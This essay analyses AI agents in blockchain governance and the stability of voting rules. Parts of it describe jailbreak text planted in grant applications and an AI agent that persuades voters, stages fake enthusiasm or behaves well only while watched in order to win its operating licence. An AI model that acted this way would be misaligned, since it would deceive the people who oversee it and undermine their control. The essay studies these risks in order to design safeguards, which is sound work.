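Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, doesn't want an AI system to govern. In a February 2025 essay, he compared AI to an engine and people to a steering wheel. He proposed that a simple, fixed rule set the terms of a contest. Anyone could enter an AI system, and humans would judge a sample of the results.

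A human jury can steer many of a network's decisions by making a few of them carefully. Suppose a network has to compare 1,000 pairs of grant applications. Competing AI systems rate every pair, a jury studies 100 pairs picked at random, and the network adopts the ratings of whichever system agreed with the jury most often. If one system would agree with the jury on 80 per cent of all pairs and another on 70 per cent, and their errors are independent, the network chooses the better one about 95 per cent of the time. If the jury studies only 25 pairs, this falls to about 79 per cent.

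A contest is also harder to cheat than a single AI judge. Buterin warned, in remarks quoted in ForkLog's *Who Governs the Bots?*, that if one system handed out the money, people would put a "jailbreak" (text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions) in their applications, along with a demand for all the funds. In an open contest, the owner of a rival system that resists the trick can profit. But the contest rewards agreement with the jury, so a system that has learned what jurors find convincing may beat one that is right.

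### An agent for each voter

In February 2026 Buterin proposed giving each voter an AI agent that would learn from the voter's writing, conversations and stated preferences, and vote accordingly. If unsure what the voter would want, the agent would supply the background and ask. Before a vote, other AI tools would gather and summarise what participants know, so that people didn't rely only on their own limited information.

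Let $q$ be the probability that the agent has its owner's view right, $K$ the cost to the owner of a wrong vote, and $c$ the cost of being interrupted. The agent should ask when

$$(1-q)K > c.$$

If an interruption costs 2 tokens and a mistake would cost 10, the agent should ask its owner when it is less than 80 per cent sure. If a mistake would cost 1,000, it should ask when it is less than 99.8 per cent sure. An agent that referred only four of the 40 proposals would spare its owner most of the work.

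Referring important proposals to owners works only if the agent can recognise them, and a harmful clause in a maintenance upgrade may look trivial. Owners also have little reason to make their agents cautious, since one vote rarely decides anything. If a vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive, a mistake that would lose the owner 1,000 tokens has an expected loss of 1 token, so the agent never asks. If every agent reasons this way, nobody checks, and a mistake they all share can decide the result. A network could instead list subjects that agents must always refer to their owners, such as permission for AI systems to copy themselves.

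Buterin would keep voters' identities and the information they supply private. An agent could enter a sealed computing environment, read a confidential report on a security flaw, and send out only its judgement. Secrecy also makes votes harder to buy, because a seller can't prove how they voted. But if nobody can inspect the agents' reasoning, an error shared by thousands of them is harder to notice.

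BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* accepts Buterin's diagnosis of low turnout but rejects his remedy of having AI vote on people's behalf. BeTrueCore, which is promoting its own voting system, would have AI agents read governance material while people cast cryptographically protected votes. This keeps the choice with people but returns much of the work to them. An AI assistant can also still influence votes by deciding which facts go into a summary.

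### Putting discretion at the base

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Nathan Schneider writes about online communities, where whoever runs the server tends to hold the power. He distinguishes deterministic mechanisms, such as counting votes, from nondeterministic ones, such as a judge's ruling. A deterministic mechanism always produces the same result from the same inputs. Governments that work seem to use both, with discretion for cases that need interpretation and predictable procedures to limit that discretion.

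Schneider used to believe that software with an administrator's powers had to be deterministic, with members plugging in modules for elections or juries. Somewhat reluctantly, he now takes seriously an arrangement in which members write a constitution in ordinary language and an AI agent with those powers carries it out. The constitution could still set voting thresholds or let a supermajority overrule the agent.

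Buterin wants AI systems to compete within fixed rules, whereas Schneider is considering using an AI system as the foundation, with fixed checks around it. An attraction of Schneider's idea is that the spending limit could adapt as the network changes. Members could write that they will risk about 10,000 tokens a day in total and that every limit should serve this purpose. If the number of agents grew from ten to a hundred, the constitutional agent could cut each one's limit from 1,000 tokens to 100 without waiting for a vote. It could also consider purchases that nobody had foreseen, such as processors for training a successor.

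Members would have to trust a constitutional agent's interpretation of their purpose, and the same model may interpret the same sentence differently on another day. Xia and colleagues note that engineers can formally verify a rule-based program against its specification, but current proof systems can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Schneider himself worries that the models may be biased and that people may just swap the work of governing for that of managing bots. A cautious network might let the agent tighten limits by itself but require a vote to loosen them.

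### How well an agent knows its owner

An agent needs a good model of the person it represents. In 2024, the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and his colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. It matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. So if someone repeats their own answers 80 per cent of the time, the language model gets about 68 per cent right.

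This is impressive for a two-hour interview, but the survey asked about familiar social and political matters. Few people have settled views on whether an agent should rent its own processors. An interview from before such agents existed may contain nothing useful about them, so a person's agent can become outdated just as a human delegate can.

*DAO-AI* (2025) is closer to network governance because it tests an AI voter on proposals from token-governed organisations. However, agreement with a group's decisions is a weak test of whether an agent can represent a person. If 95 of 100 proposals pass, a program that always votes yes agrees with the group 95 per cent of the time, but it votes against the wishes of a member who opposed 20 of the proposals on all 20. A better test would be to have each owner vote privately after reading the proposal, then compare that vote with the agent's.

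Live trials have mostly measured activity. In September 2024 Arbitrum's members lent a voting pool run by Event Horizon 7 million ARB, the network's token, for a year. The pool was meant to give people with few tokens a say. Event Horizon reported that an average of 15.2 people voted on its last five proposals, up from about seven. If the pool cast all 7 million tokens, each of those voters directed about 460,000 on average.

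The project then moved towards AI agents. *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* describes agents that summarise and translate forum debates, suggest improvements to proposals and give reasons for their votes. A plausible reason helps an owner spot a misunderstanding, but it doesn't prove that the agent voted for that reason.

When Arbitrum's members considered cutting the loan, the delegate Areta voted to reduce it to 100,000 ARB because the use of agents departed from the original purpose. Areta opposed cutting it to zero, fearing that withdrawing all the tokens would make quorums harder to reach. Another delegate, Curia, voted for zero. Areta's concern about quorums is a reason to keep any pool that votes regularly, even if it votes badly.

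Shreves reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that the platform had more than 200 agents at its peak, and that they processed over $204 million in delegated votes. Event Horizon credits the same sum to its community and describes it as cumulative across proposals and organisations, so the same tokens may be counted many times. Neither figure shows how often an agent voted as its owner would have. Shreves also reports that several such projects failed between September 2025 and March 2026. One, x23.ai, had worked with 29 DAOs and closed to pursue products with "clearer, repeatable value". This suggests weak demand, but doesn't show that the agents were inaccurate.

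### When a thousand agents count as five

Even if each agent is fairly accurate, a thousand agents may add little to what a handful would have said. Suppose $n$ agents vote on a question with a right answer. Each vote has variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

An average of $m$ independent votes would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

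$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000/200.8, or about five. Adding agents until there are a million barely increases it, because it can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is five here.

| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |

The formula assumes that all votes have equal weight and variance, and that every pair of votes has the same correlation. The correlation must also be between the agents' errors rather than their votes, because if 1,000 owners agree on a question of taste, their agents should vote alike.

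The formula describes how much the average varies, which differs from how often the majority is right. Suppose each of 1,000 agents is right 70 per cent of the time and $\rho$ is 0.2. If they all copy one answer on a fifth of questions and judge independently on the rest, their majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. Now suppose half the questions are easy, with each agent right 90.5 per cent of the time, and half contain a trap that lowers this to 49.5 per cent. Average accuracy and correlation are unchanged, but the majority is right only about 69 per cent of the time, no better than one agent. Five independent voters would be right 84 per cent of the time. The figure of five is therefore useful as a warning, but not as a prediction of how good a particular decision will be.

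When agents vote on their owners' behalf, the direction of their errors can matter more than the number. Suppose 480 owners support a proposal and 520 oppose it. If each agent independently has a 10 per cent chance of voting the wrong way, about 100 agents misrepresent their owners, but the proposal still fails about 96 per cent of the time. If a shared bias instead makes the agents of 52 opponents vote in favour, the proposal passes by 532 to 468.

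Different companies' models may share such biases because they were trained on much of the same text. In one round published by the MIT Media Lab, GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered a question eight times, and all 16 answers favoured a small, tightly limited pilot. One question isn't enough to measure correlation, and the pilot may have been the sensible choice. Still, counting those answers as 16 separate opinions would have been a mistake.

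### An agent that shapes its own electorate

Agents may also change what the owners want. In the licensing scheme of Chandra and colleagues, an agent receives computing power only if enough people support it. The agent can't contribute, but unlike a publicly funded bridge, it can persuade those who do, stage fake public enthusiasm, or behave well while people are watching. Chandra and colleagues expect its track record to be among the strongest influences on people's beliefs about it, so making that record look good would help it win support.

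Let $\theta$ list what the agent is worth to each person in their own unmanipulated judgement, and $\tilde\theta$ what they come to believe it is worth after the agent has worked on them. Write $D$ for the decision to run the agent or not. Chandra and colleagues call a mechanism $\delta$-robust if no manipulation up to size $\delta$ changes that decision:

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|\le\delta \;\Rightarrow\; D(\tilde\theta)=D(\theta).$$

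They leave open which mechanisms meet this standard. No useful mechanism meets it for every possible $\theta$, because any mechanism that approves some agents and refuses others has a boundary between the two, and near that boundary an arbitrarily small push changes the decision. At best, a network can be protected only when the true result isn't close to the boundary.

Under quadratic aggregation, an agent may need to change voters' valuations surprisingly little to get approval to run. Suppose four supporters each contribute 4 tokens and one objector contributes 36. Support is (4 × 2)² = 64 and opposition is 36, so the difference is 28, short of the 40 the agent needs to start. The agent could close the gap by getting each supporter to value it at 4.75 tokens, an increase of 3 in all, or by persuading the objector to drop from 36 to 24. It could also convince someone indifferent that it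 is worth about half a token, which would raise support to (8 + 0.72)², or about 76, and allow it to run. Because the rule rewards breadth of support, it also rewards a manipulator for creating slight support among many people.

If the agent can raise the indifferent person's valuation to 4 tokens, the difference becomes 64, so the margin would have to exceed 64 to stop the agent. That margin would also exclude an agent with five genuine supporters, because the contributions are identical in both cases.

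Chandra and colleagues suggest three measures to limit manipulation, though they accept that these would not eliminate it. Forecasts and compensation should depend on verified outcomes instead of public feeling. Those who operate the agent should be separate from those who govern it. A vote to halt should lead to a pause and a review with due process, because a halt that took effect immediately would itself invite manipulation.

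### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

People might resist such persuasion, and until recently nobody knew whether AI systems could persuade people better than skilled humans could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader, then rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table compares the change in these participants' ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

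| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, been paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans.

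The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and whether people felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

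In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. However, an agent seeking a licence needs people's support only while the vote is open, so it could talk to them the week before and do the same next quarter.

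These experiments tested paid volunteers in online surveys, not voters in a network. The participants had no tokens at stake, and nobody argued the other side during the conversation. A miner whose income depends on a reward formula may be much harder to persuade than a survey participant with mild views on public policy. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the AI systems to persuade, so the results don't show whether an agent would lobby for itself. Few token holders would sit through a 14-minute conversation about a software upgrade, though an agent they use every day would have less trouble getting their attention.

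### What the safeguards can do

*Barring the governed system from voting* is easy to justify and should have few drawbacks. But the bar is less effective if the voters' representatives run on the same underlying model as the agent they are judging, because the model would then be voting on itself on behalf of many owners. To be useful, the bar would therefore have to cover the model as well as the account. To enforce it, the network needs to know which model each representative runs on. ForkLog describes a proposal by the entrepreneur Sean Neville for signed credentials that tie an agent to its owner, its permissions and whoever is liable for it. A network could add the model to such a credential.

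*Judging by verified outcomes* protects decisions made after the agent has run. In the scheme of Chandra and colleagues, it can't stop an agent from winning its first licence through persuasion. It could inform renewals if voters saw an audited record before they contributed. Where harm is diffuse or delayed, people fall back on their impressions, which the agent can influence.

*Using different models* reduces shared errors but not without limit. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.4 between agents on the same model and 0.1 between agents on different ones. With very many agents spread evenly over $k$ models, the effective number of independent votes approaches

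$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.3/k}.$$

One model gives 2.5 independent votes, four give 5.7, and adding more never gives more than ten. Using different models also doesn't help the owners if they have all been listening to the same persuasive agent.

*Disclosure* seems weak as a warning to voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Disclosure is more useful to auditors, who could search a complete log of the agent's messages for false claims or for different promises to different voters. A stronger measure would be to limit the agent to short messages at human speed. In the experiments, this removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. The agent would still argue as well as they did, and could do so with thousands of people at once.

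*Human juries* offer better conditions for judgement because a network can draw jurors at random, keep the agent from contacting them and give them time to question both sides. If a jury replaces a vote, however, a small one can misrepresent the members. When 60 per cent of members oppose an agent, most of a 15-person jury will support it about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a jury of 101. Jurors may also be no better than Hackenburg and colleagues' participants at recognising false claims, so they need an independent investigator to check the evidence.

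### An experiment with a flawed agent

A fair test has to separate persuasion from information, because an agent's messages might give people good reasons to change their minds. A network could build two pilot agents in a sealed test environment, one sound and one with a planted flaw that its messages conceal. Participants would vote on whether to license one or the other, with real money depending on how that agent performs in the test. A good safeguard would reduce support for the flawed agent while leaving support for the sound one mostly intact.

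The organisers would randomly divide participants into five groups for each agent. One group would receive only a neutral description. The other four would also hear from the agent, one with no safeguard and the others with either a label on its messages, an audited record, or a jury's findings. Every participant would also have a personal AI representative, half of them built on the same model as the governed agent and half on another company's. Each owner would cast a private ballot before seeing how their representative voted. The organisers could then count how often representatives voted against their owners' wishes, measure the correlation between the representatives' errors, and see whether those built on the agent's model leaned in its favour.

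If messages raised support from 40 to 50 per cent, the organisers would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Participants talk to one another, so it would be safer to assign whole communities to the same group. Members of a community tend to vote alike, which multiplies the number of people needed by $1+(n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the size of each community and $\rho$ is the correlation between its members' votes. With communities of 50 and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 3.45, so each group needs about 1,330 people and all ten need more than 13,000. Few networks have that many active voters, so several would have to run the test together or recruit people from outside.

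## Whether rules that can rewrite themselves remain shared

Participants can usually vote to repeal rules that establish a jury, bar related models or limit an agent's messages, and they can also vote to change the voting procedure itself. They may have good reason to change it, since a procedure designed for ten simple agents may be too slow or too lax for a hundred capable ones. But they must use the current procedure to decide whether to replace it, so those who hold the most power now also have the most say over who holds power next.

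A decision rule is *self-maintaining* if people who use it to vote on replacing it end up keeping it. If few rules have this property, and those few concentrate power, a network that starts out shared may not stay shared.

### Thresholds that change themselves

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study rules that give everyone one vote and pass a change when at least $s$ of the $n$ members support it. Members choose a threshold before they know which proposals will come up. They know only how likely each member is to favour a change, and each wants the threshold that gives them the best chance of getting their way. If $U_i(s)$ is that chance for member *i*, the threshold $s$ is self-maintaining when, for every other threshold $s'$,

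$$\#\{i : U_i(s') > U_i(s)\} < s.$$

In words, too few members prefer any alternative to vote it in. Members who are indifferent count as supporters of the existing rule.

If the number of members is odd and all are equally likely to favour change, simple majority is the only self-maintaining threshold, even if each member dislikes 99 per cent of proposals. The threshold matters only when members disagree, and each member is then more likely to be on the larger side. If three of five members support a change, each has a three-fifths chance of being one of them, so each would want it to pass.

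The result changes when members differ. One of Barberà and Jackson's examples has two groups, here called miners and validators. The six miners each favour 99 per cent of changes, and the four validators each favour 1 per cent. If exactly four of the ten members support a change, nearly all four are probably miners, so each miner has almost a two-thirds chance of supporting it. With three supporters, the chance is just under half. The miners' ideal threshold is therefore four votes, and by similar reasoning the validators' is eight.

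A simple majority of six would not last in this network, because the six miners could lower the threshold to four to make change easier. The four validators would then have enough votes to raise it to eight, and the six miners would be too few to lower it again.

Some groups never settle on a voting threshold. In another five-member example, three members can lower the threshold from three votes to two, and the other two can then raise it back. Barberà and Jackson show that a self-maintaining threshold always exists if the group rules out thresholds below a majority, though it may be higher than a simple majority.

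### Rules that choose themselves

In *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, Koray (2000) asks whether a voting rule would choose itself over its rivals when everyone's preferences are already known and voters judge each rule by the option it would pick.

Suppose nine voters must decide whether to publish, sell or retire a model. Four rank the options publish, sell, retire. Three rank them retire, sell, publish, and two rank them sell, retire, publish. Under the existing rule, the option with the most first choices wins, so they publish. A rival rule picks the option that beats each of the others in a majority vote, which is selling. If the voters use the existing rule to choose between the two rules, they replace it with the rival by five votes to four, because five of them prefer selling to publishing.

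Koray proves that a voting rule that treats all options alike and picks any option that everyone ranks first will always choose itself only if it is a dictatorship. To always choose itself, a rule must compare any two options without regard to the rest, and Arrow's theorem then implies a dictator. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025), in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, show that comparing only two rules at a time doesn't avoid this result. But when one option beats every other by majority, as selling does here, a rule that picks that option does choose itself.

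### Three voters and six rules

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) combines these two lines of work with DAOs in mind. DAOs write their voting rules into software and seldom have a separate procedure for changing them. Their members often have unequal voting power, so Gafni drops Barberà and Jackson's requirement of equal votes. He also drops Koray's requirement that a rule treat the existing arrangement like any other option, because most organisations don't treat it that way.

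Let $v_i$ be 1 if voter *i* supports a proposal and 0 if not, and let $f(v)$ be the result under rule $f$. The rule's value to voter *i* is the chance that the result matches their wish:

$$u_i(f) = \Pr[f(v) = v_i].$$

Suppose three voters are each equally likely to support or oppose any future proposal, independently of the others. Under unanimity, a voter who opposes a proposal always gets their way, while a voter who supports it gets their way only if both others also support it, which happens a quarter of the time. A voter's overall chance of getting their way is therefore ½ + ½ × ¼ = 5/8. Under majority rule, a voter loses only when both others disagree with them, which also happens a quarter of the time, so the chance is 3/4.

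| A change passes if | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Any two agree | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 agree | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Voter 1 or voter 2 wants it | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Voter 1 and at least one other agree | 7/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Voter 1 wants it | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under unanimity, all three voters prefer majority rule, so they vote unanimously to adopt it. Gafni compares this to the American Articles of Confederation, which required the consent of all 13 states and were soon replaced by a constitution that needed the consent of only nine.

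Majority rule can end even if the voters who replace it gain nothing. Voters 1 and 2 would do equally well if a change needed only the two of them to agree, so they have no reason to prefer or oppose that rule. Majority rule survives if either of them votes to keep it, but if both vote for the new rule, majority rule ends and voter 3 loses all influence.

The fourth rule in the table is more dangerous because it can take the group from majority rule to dictatorship in two votes. Voters 1 and 2 are again indifferent between it and majority rule, but once it is in force, either of them can pass any change alone. Voter 1 can then become dictator, which raises voter 1's chance of getting their way from 3/4 to 1 and cuts voter 2's to 1/2. With a chance of 1, voter 1 never agrees to another change.

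Gafni proves that this weakness is general. If voters' preferences are even and independent, and indifferent voters may vote either way, dictatorship is the only self-maintaining rule under which extra support never defeats a proposal and a unanimous group always gets its way.

The proof starts with a group just large enough to pass a change and picks two of its members. It then constructs a new rule that adds two winning groups, each made up of the original group minus one of the pair. The other members belong to both new groups, so they gain. Each of the pair belongs to one and is left out of the other, so their gains and losses cancel. If the pair vote for the new rule, it passes. With three voters and majority rule, this construction produces the rule that lets either voter 1 or voter 2 act alone.

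A network could bar that rule by requiring every change to have the support of more than half the total voting weight. Gafni shows that at least one more rule survives this requirement, which lets voter 1 make changes with the support of any one other voter. Voter 1 gets their way seven-eighths of the time under this rule, so the requirement does little to keep control shared.

### How loyalty helps

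Indifferent voters may well vote to keep the existing rule. If they do, majority rule survives in a group of three, because no alternative benefits two voters at once. But in a larger group, their votes aren't enough to keep majority rule in place.

With five voters, each gets their way 11/16 of the time (about 69 per cent). Any three of them have enough votes to exclude the other two, and if the three then decide by majority among themselves, each gets their way 75 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, each gets their way about 54 per cent of the time, and 51 of them could raise this to nearly 56 per cent by excluding the other 50. A majority of the 51 could then exclude more voters, and six such votes could reduce the group from 101 to 51, 27, 15, 9, 5 and finally 3.

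Gafni finds that if indifferent voters stay loyal, only three kinds of rule survive under any shared beliefs voters have about future proposals. They are dictatorship, majority rule among three fixed people, and rules under which one person has a veto but needs a partner to pass anything. In each of them, two people who can pass a change together already win whenever they agree, so no other rule can make both better off. Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, had reached the same list in a different way. Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *Minimal Stable Voting Rules*, assumes instead that voters want power for its own sake. According to Gafni, the only weighted rules that survive under this approach are dictatorships, given some further conditions.

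### Beliefs and foresight

The results also depend on what voters expect. If everyone thinks one coming decision matters more than all the others, those who will win it under the present rule want to keep that rule. Gafni proves that for any rule that never lets a group and its opponents both pass what they want, some shared belief of this kind can sustain that rule. But no ordinary voting rule survives every possible belief if indifferent voters may vote either way. Even a dictator may give up power if they expect the new rule to produce the same decisions, and Gafni cites the Roman emperor Diocletian, who abdicated voluntarily.

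Foresight can also protect a shared rule. The six miners would have kept the majority threshold if they had realised that the validators could use a lower one against them. Some of the 51 voters might refuse to exclude the other 50 because they themselves could be excluded next.

Gafni tested every weighted majority rule for groups of three, four and five, again with even and independent preferences. Foresight made no difference with three voters. With four, it added ten self-maintaining rules to the 30 that loyalty alone preserves, and with five, it added 86 to the original 80. Under one of the new five-voter rules, a change passes if the fifth voter and any two others support it, or if the other four all do. The fifth voter gets their way 81 per cent of the time and the others 62.5 per cent. Nobody is powerless, and the five voters' rates add up to more than under any of the original 80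 rules.

Simple majority among five voters still fails, because three who exclude the other two end up with a rule that lasts, so the next vote doesn't threaten them. Gafni has no general result for larger groups, so these calculations can't show whether foresight would protect a network of several hundred.

Voters may also care about making correct decisions. In an extension of his model, Gafni gives each member of the ruling group a payoff that combines an equal share of the network's wealth with the chance that the group's majority is right. When voters are right 60 per cent of the time and wealth has a weight of 0.6, a committee of 217 can keep itself in place. But so can a dictatorship or a very small group, and which one emerges depends on how many people hold power at the start. When the weight on wealth is 0.9, the large committee no longer survives.

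A large committee is also less stable when its voters are more accurate. Three people who are each right 95 per cent of the time reach a correct majority more than 99 per cent of the time, so further members would add almost nothing to accuracy and would each take a share of the wealth. Gafni concludes that if AI improves people's judgement, the group that stays in power may become much smaller.

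### Why the theorem is not a forecast

Gafni's theorem shows that every shared rule has a rival rule that indifferent voters could adopt. Somebody would still have to find the rival, propose it and get the right people to vote for it. The theorem gives no estimate of how likely this is or how long it would take.

Real members also have more to consider than their chance of winning the next vote. If 51 people exclude 50 others, those 50 can sell their tokens or copy the code and start a rival network, and the 51 may end up controlling very little. Gafni offers his practical lessons for DAOs only as "rough structural metaphors".

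Power can also concentrate without any vote on the rules. In Bittensor, three key-holders already control upgrades, and they did not need a sequence of votes to gain that control. Voting power shifts when tokens change hands, and Gafni cites research in which the balance shifted shortly before more than 14 per cent of decisions. A network that passed every test in these models could still lose shared control through the token market.

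The theory is most useful for finding weak points. Before adopting a rule, members can list the smallest groups able to amend it and ask what each would gain from amending it.

### A separate rule for amendments

The most common safeguard is to make the voting rule harder to change than anything else. Barberà and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing that rule, is self-maintaining in every group they consider. Gafni extends this to weighted voting where one of two opposing camps always wins, provided that indifferent voters support the existing rule. Whenever a rival rule would produce a different decision, that decision must favour the camp with less weight. The rival rule therefore can't benefit everyone, and at least one person will refuse to adopt it.

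A two-thirds threshold is less reliable. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, 11 of 16 voters are eager for change and want to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below a majority. Eleven is just over two-thirds of 16, so they can lower it.

The problem is worse when amending a rule takes fewer votes than making a decision under it. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 per cent and passed with 53.4 per cent, less than the new threshold. An AI network would have the same problem if publishing a model required two-thirds of the vote but a simple majority could approve a software upgrade that removed the requirement.

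Hermida-Rivera (2025) gives another reason to use a separate rule. Among rules that meet several standard democratic conditions, the only one that is stable in his sense picks a voter at random and lets that voter decide. Few networks would accept this for a choice about dangerous agents, so they need a source of stability outside the ordinary voting rule.

Gafni is sceptical of separate amendment rules because control over budgets, appointments and emergencies can make them meaningless. For example, a majority too small to abolish an evaluator's veto might stop paying the evaluator. The high threshold for abolishing the veto would still apply, but nobody would be left to use the veto.

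An amendment rule also can't protect an ordinary rule that is too demanding. Suppose a network needs more than 80 per cent of all votes to do anything, and its members form three equal blocs. If everyone expects each proposal to have the support of two blocs, they will expect nothing to pass. Each member will favour two-thirds of the proposals and so get their way only on the third they oppose. If two blocs were enough to pass a proposal, each member would get their way two-thirds of the time. Everyone would therefore vote to lower the threshold, and the change would pass even if amendments required unanimity.

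### Tezos

Tezos, a blockchain launched in 2018, has one of the longest records of amending its own rules by vote. Its voters, called bakers, run the machines that process transactions. Each baker's vote counts in proportion to the coins they own and those other holders have delegated to them.

An amendment takes about ten weeks. Bakers propose upgrades, vote on the most popular one, wait two weeks and vote again. If it passes, they have two more weeks to prepare before it takes effect. In both votes, at least 80 per cent of the yes and no votes must be in favour, and turnout must reach a minimum that depends on turnout in earlier votes.

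The first amendment took effect in May 2019, and bakers had adopted close to 20 by the end of 2025. Some of these changed the amendment procedure itself. In October 2019, bakers limited the turnout requirement to between 20 and 70 per cent, so that a series of high-turnout votes can't raise it beyond what later votes can reach. In early 2021, they shortened each stage from about 23 days to 14 and added the preparation period. The 80 per cent threshold has remained, and in 2023 it blocked a proposal called Oxford, whose developers had to return with a revised version.

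Tezos uses the same procedure for ordinary upgrades and for changes to the procedure itself, an arrangement that Barberà and Jackson call "dangerously simplistic". The model predicts that if bakers were all alike, they would replace the 80 per cent threshold with a simple majority. They haven't done so in more than seven years. Perhaps they are loyal to the existing rule, or fear that decisions by a narrow majority would split the network. Or most upgrades may be technical improvements with such wide support that the threshold rarely matters.

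The Tezos record is good evidence that a network can revise its rules repeatedly without one voter taking over the procedure. It is weaker evidence that control is widely shared, because a few development teams have written most of the proposals. Tezos bakers also vote mainly on blockchain software, whose effects are easier to test in advance than those of a new AI agent.

### Expiry dates, protected rights and staged adoption

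High amendment thresholds protect outdated rules as well as good ones. If changing a rule takes 80 per cent of the vote, anyone with slightly more than 20 per cent can keep it indefinitely. An *expiry date* shifts the burden to the old rule's supporters, who must get it renewed, as with an agent's licence.

The fallback rule that applies after expiry matters at least as much as the expiry date. Suppose the three voters' majority rule expires every year unless they renew it. If the fallback is unanimity, each voter's chance of getting their way would drop from 3/4 to 5/8, so all three want to renew. If the fallback lets voter 1 decide alone, voter 1 wants the majority rule to lapse, and can block renewal if it has to be unanimous. The fallback should therefore be one that no powerful group prefers to renewal. It should also let the network restrict a dangerous agent while members argue about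 which rule to adopt next.

*Protected rights* are limits that ordinary votes can't override. A rule that no one may lose their vote without consenting would stop the 51 from excluding the 50, and would protect voter 3 from the other two. Equal voting power could also be protected. Gafni shows that if every rule must count votes equally, and an odd number of loyal voters have independent and equally likely preferences, simple majority is once again the only rule that lasts. But to guarantee equal voting power, the network would have to check identities.

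Rights can become outdated too. If a network had guaranteed every operator the right to run agents without approval, it would have trouble stopping those agents once they learned to copy themselves. It seems safer to protect people's procedural rights, such as the right to vote, to be told of changes and to leave, than to protect any permission given to an AI system. Someone also has to enforce these rights, because code can't do it alone if an upgrade can rewrite the code.

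*Staged adoption* lets members try a new rule before they depend on it. A network could first count each vote under both the old and new rules and publish the differences. It could then use the new rule for small grants, and only later for upgrades. During the trial, members must still be able to cancel the new rule by a vote under the old one. Otherwise, if voters 1 and 2 took control through the new rule, they could refuse to give it up when the trial ended. Staged adoption takes little effort, but it adds delay and may not reveal a flaw that appears only when the stakes are high.

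### An outdated rule or a captured one

Reducing the risk of keeping an outdated rule increases the risk that a few people will capture the procedure. Suppose 15 members vote independently on amendments. Each has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a reform the network needs and a 40 per cent chance of supporting a harmful but well-presented one.

| Votes needed | Chance a needed reform passes | Chance a harmful one passes |
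|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 99.6 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 10 of 15 | 94 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
| 12 of 15 | 65 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 15 of 15 | 4 per cent | Almost zero |

Repeated attempts weaken the case for a threshold of ten votes, which looks like a good compromise for a single proposal. If someone tries 20 times to pass a harmful amendment and members judge each attempt afresh, at least one succeeds about half the time with a threshold of ten, but only about 4 per cent of the time with a threshold of 12. Supporters of a needed reform can also try again, and three attempts would give them a 96 per cent chance of success at the higher threshold.

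These figures make the higher threshold look better than it would be in practice, because real opponents don't reconsider from scratch at each vote. A miner who profits from an old reward formula will probably block its replacement every time. Repeated votes help most when members rejected a reform because they were busy or confused, and least when they benefit from the old rule.

The two errors also differ in how easily members can correct them. Members who reject a good reform can use the same procedure to reconsider it next quarter, but if they approve an amendment that takes away their votes, they may have no way to reverse it. This is a reason to set a very high threshold for changes to who votes and how their votes count. Yet an outdated limit on AI agents can also cause permanent harm while members wait to change it. Such limits should therefore expire, and tightening them should be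 easier than changing the voting procedure.

### Evidence about lock-in and capture

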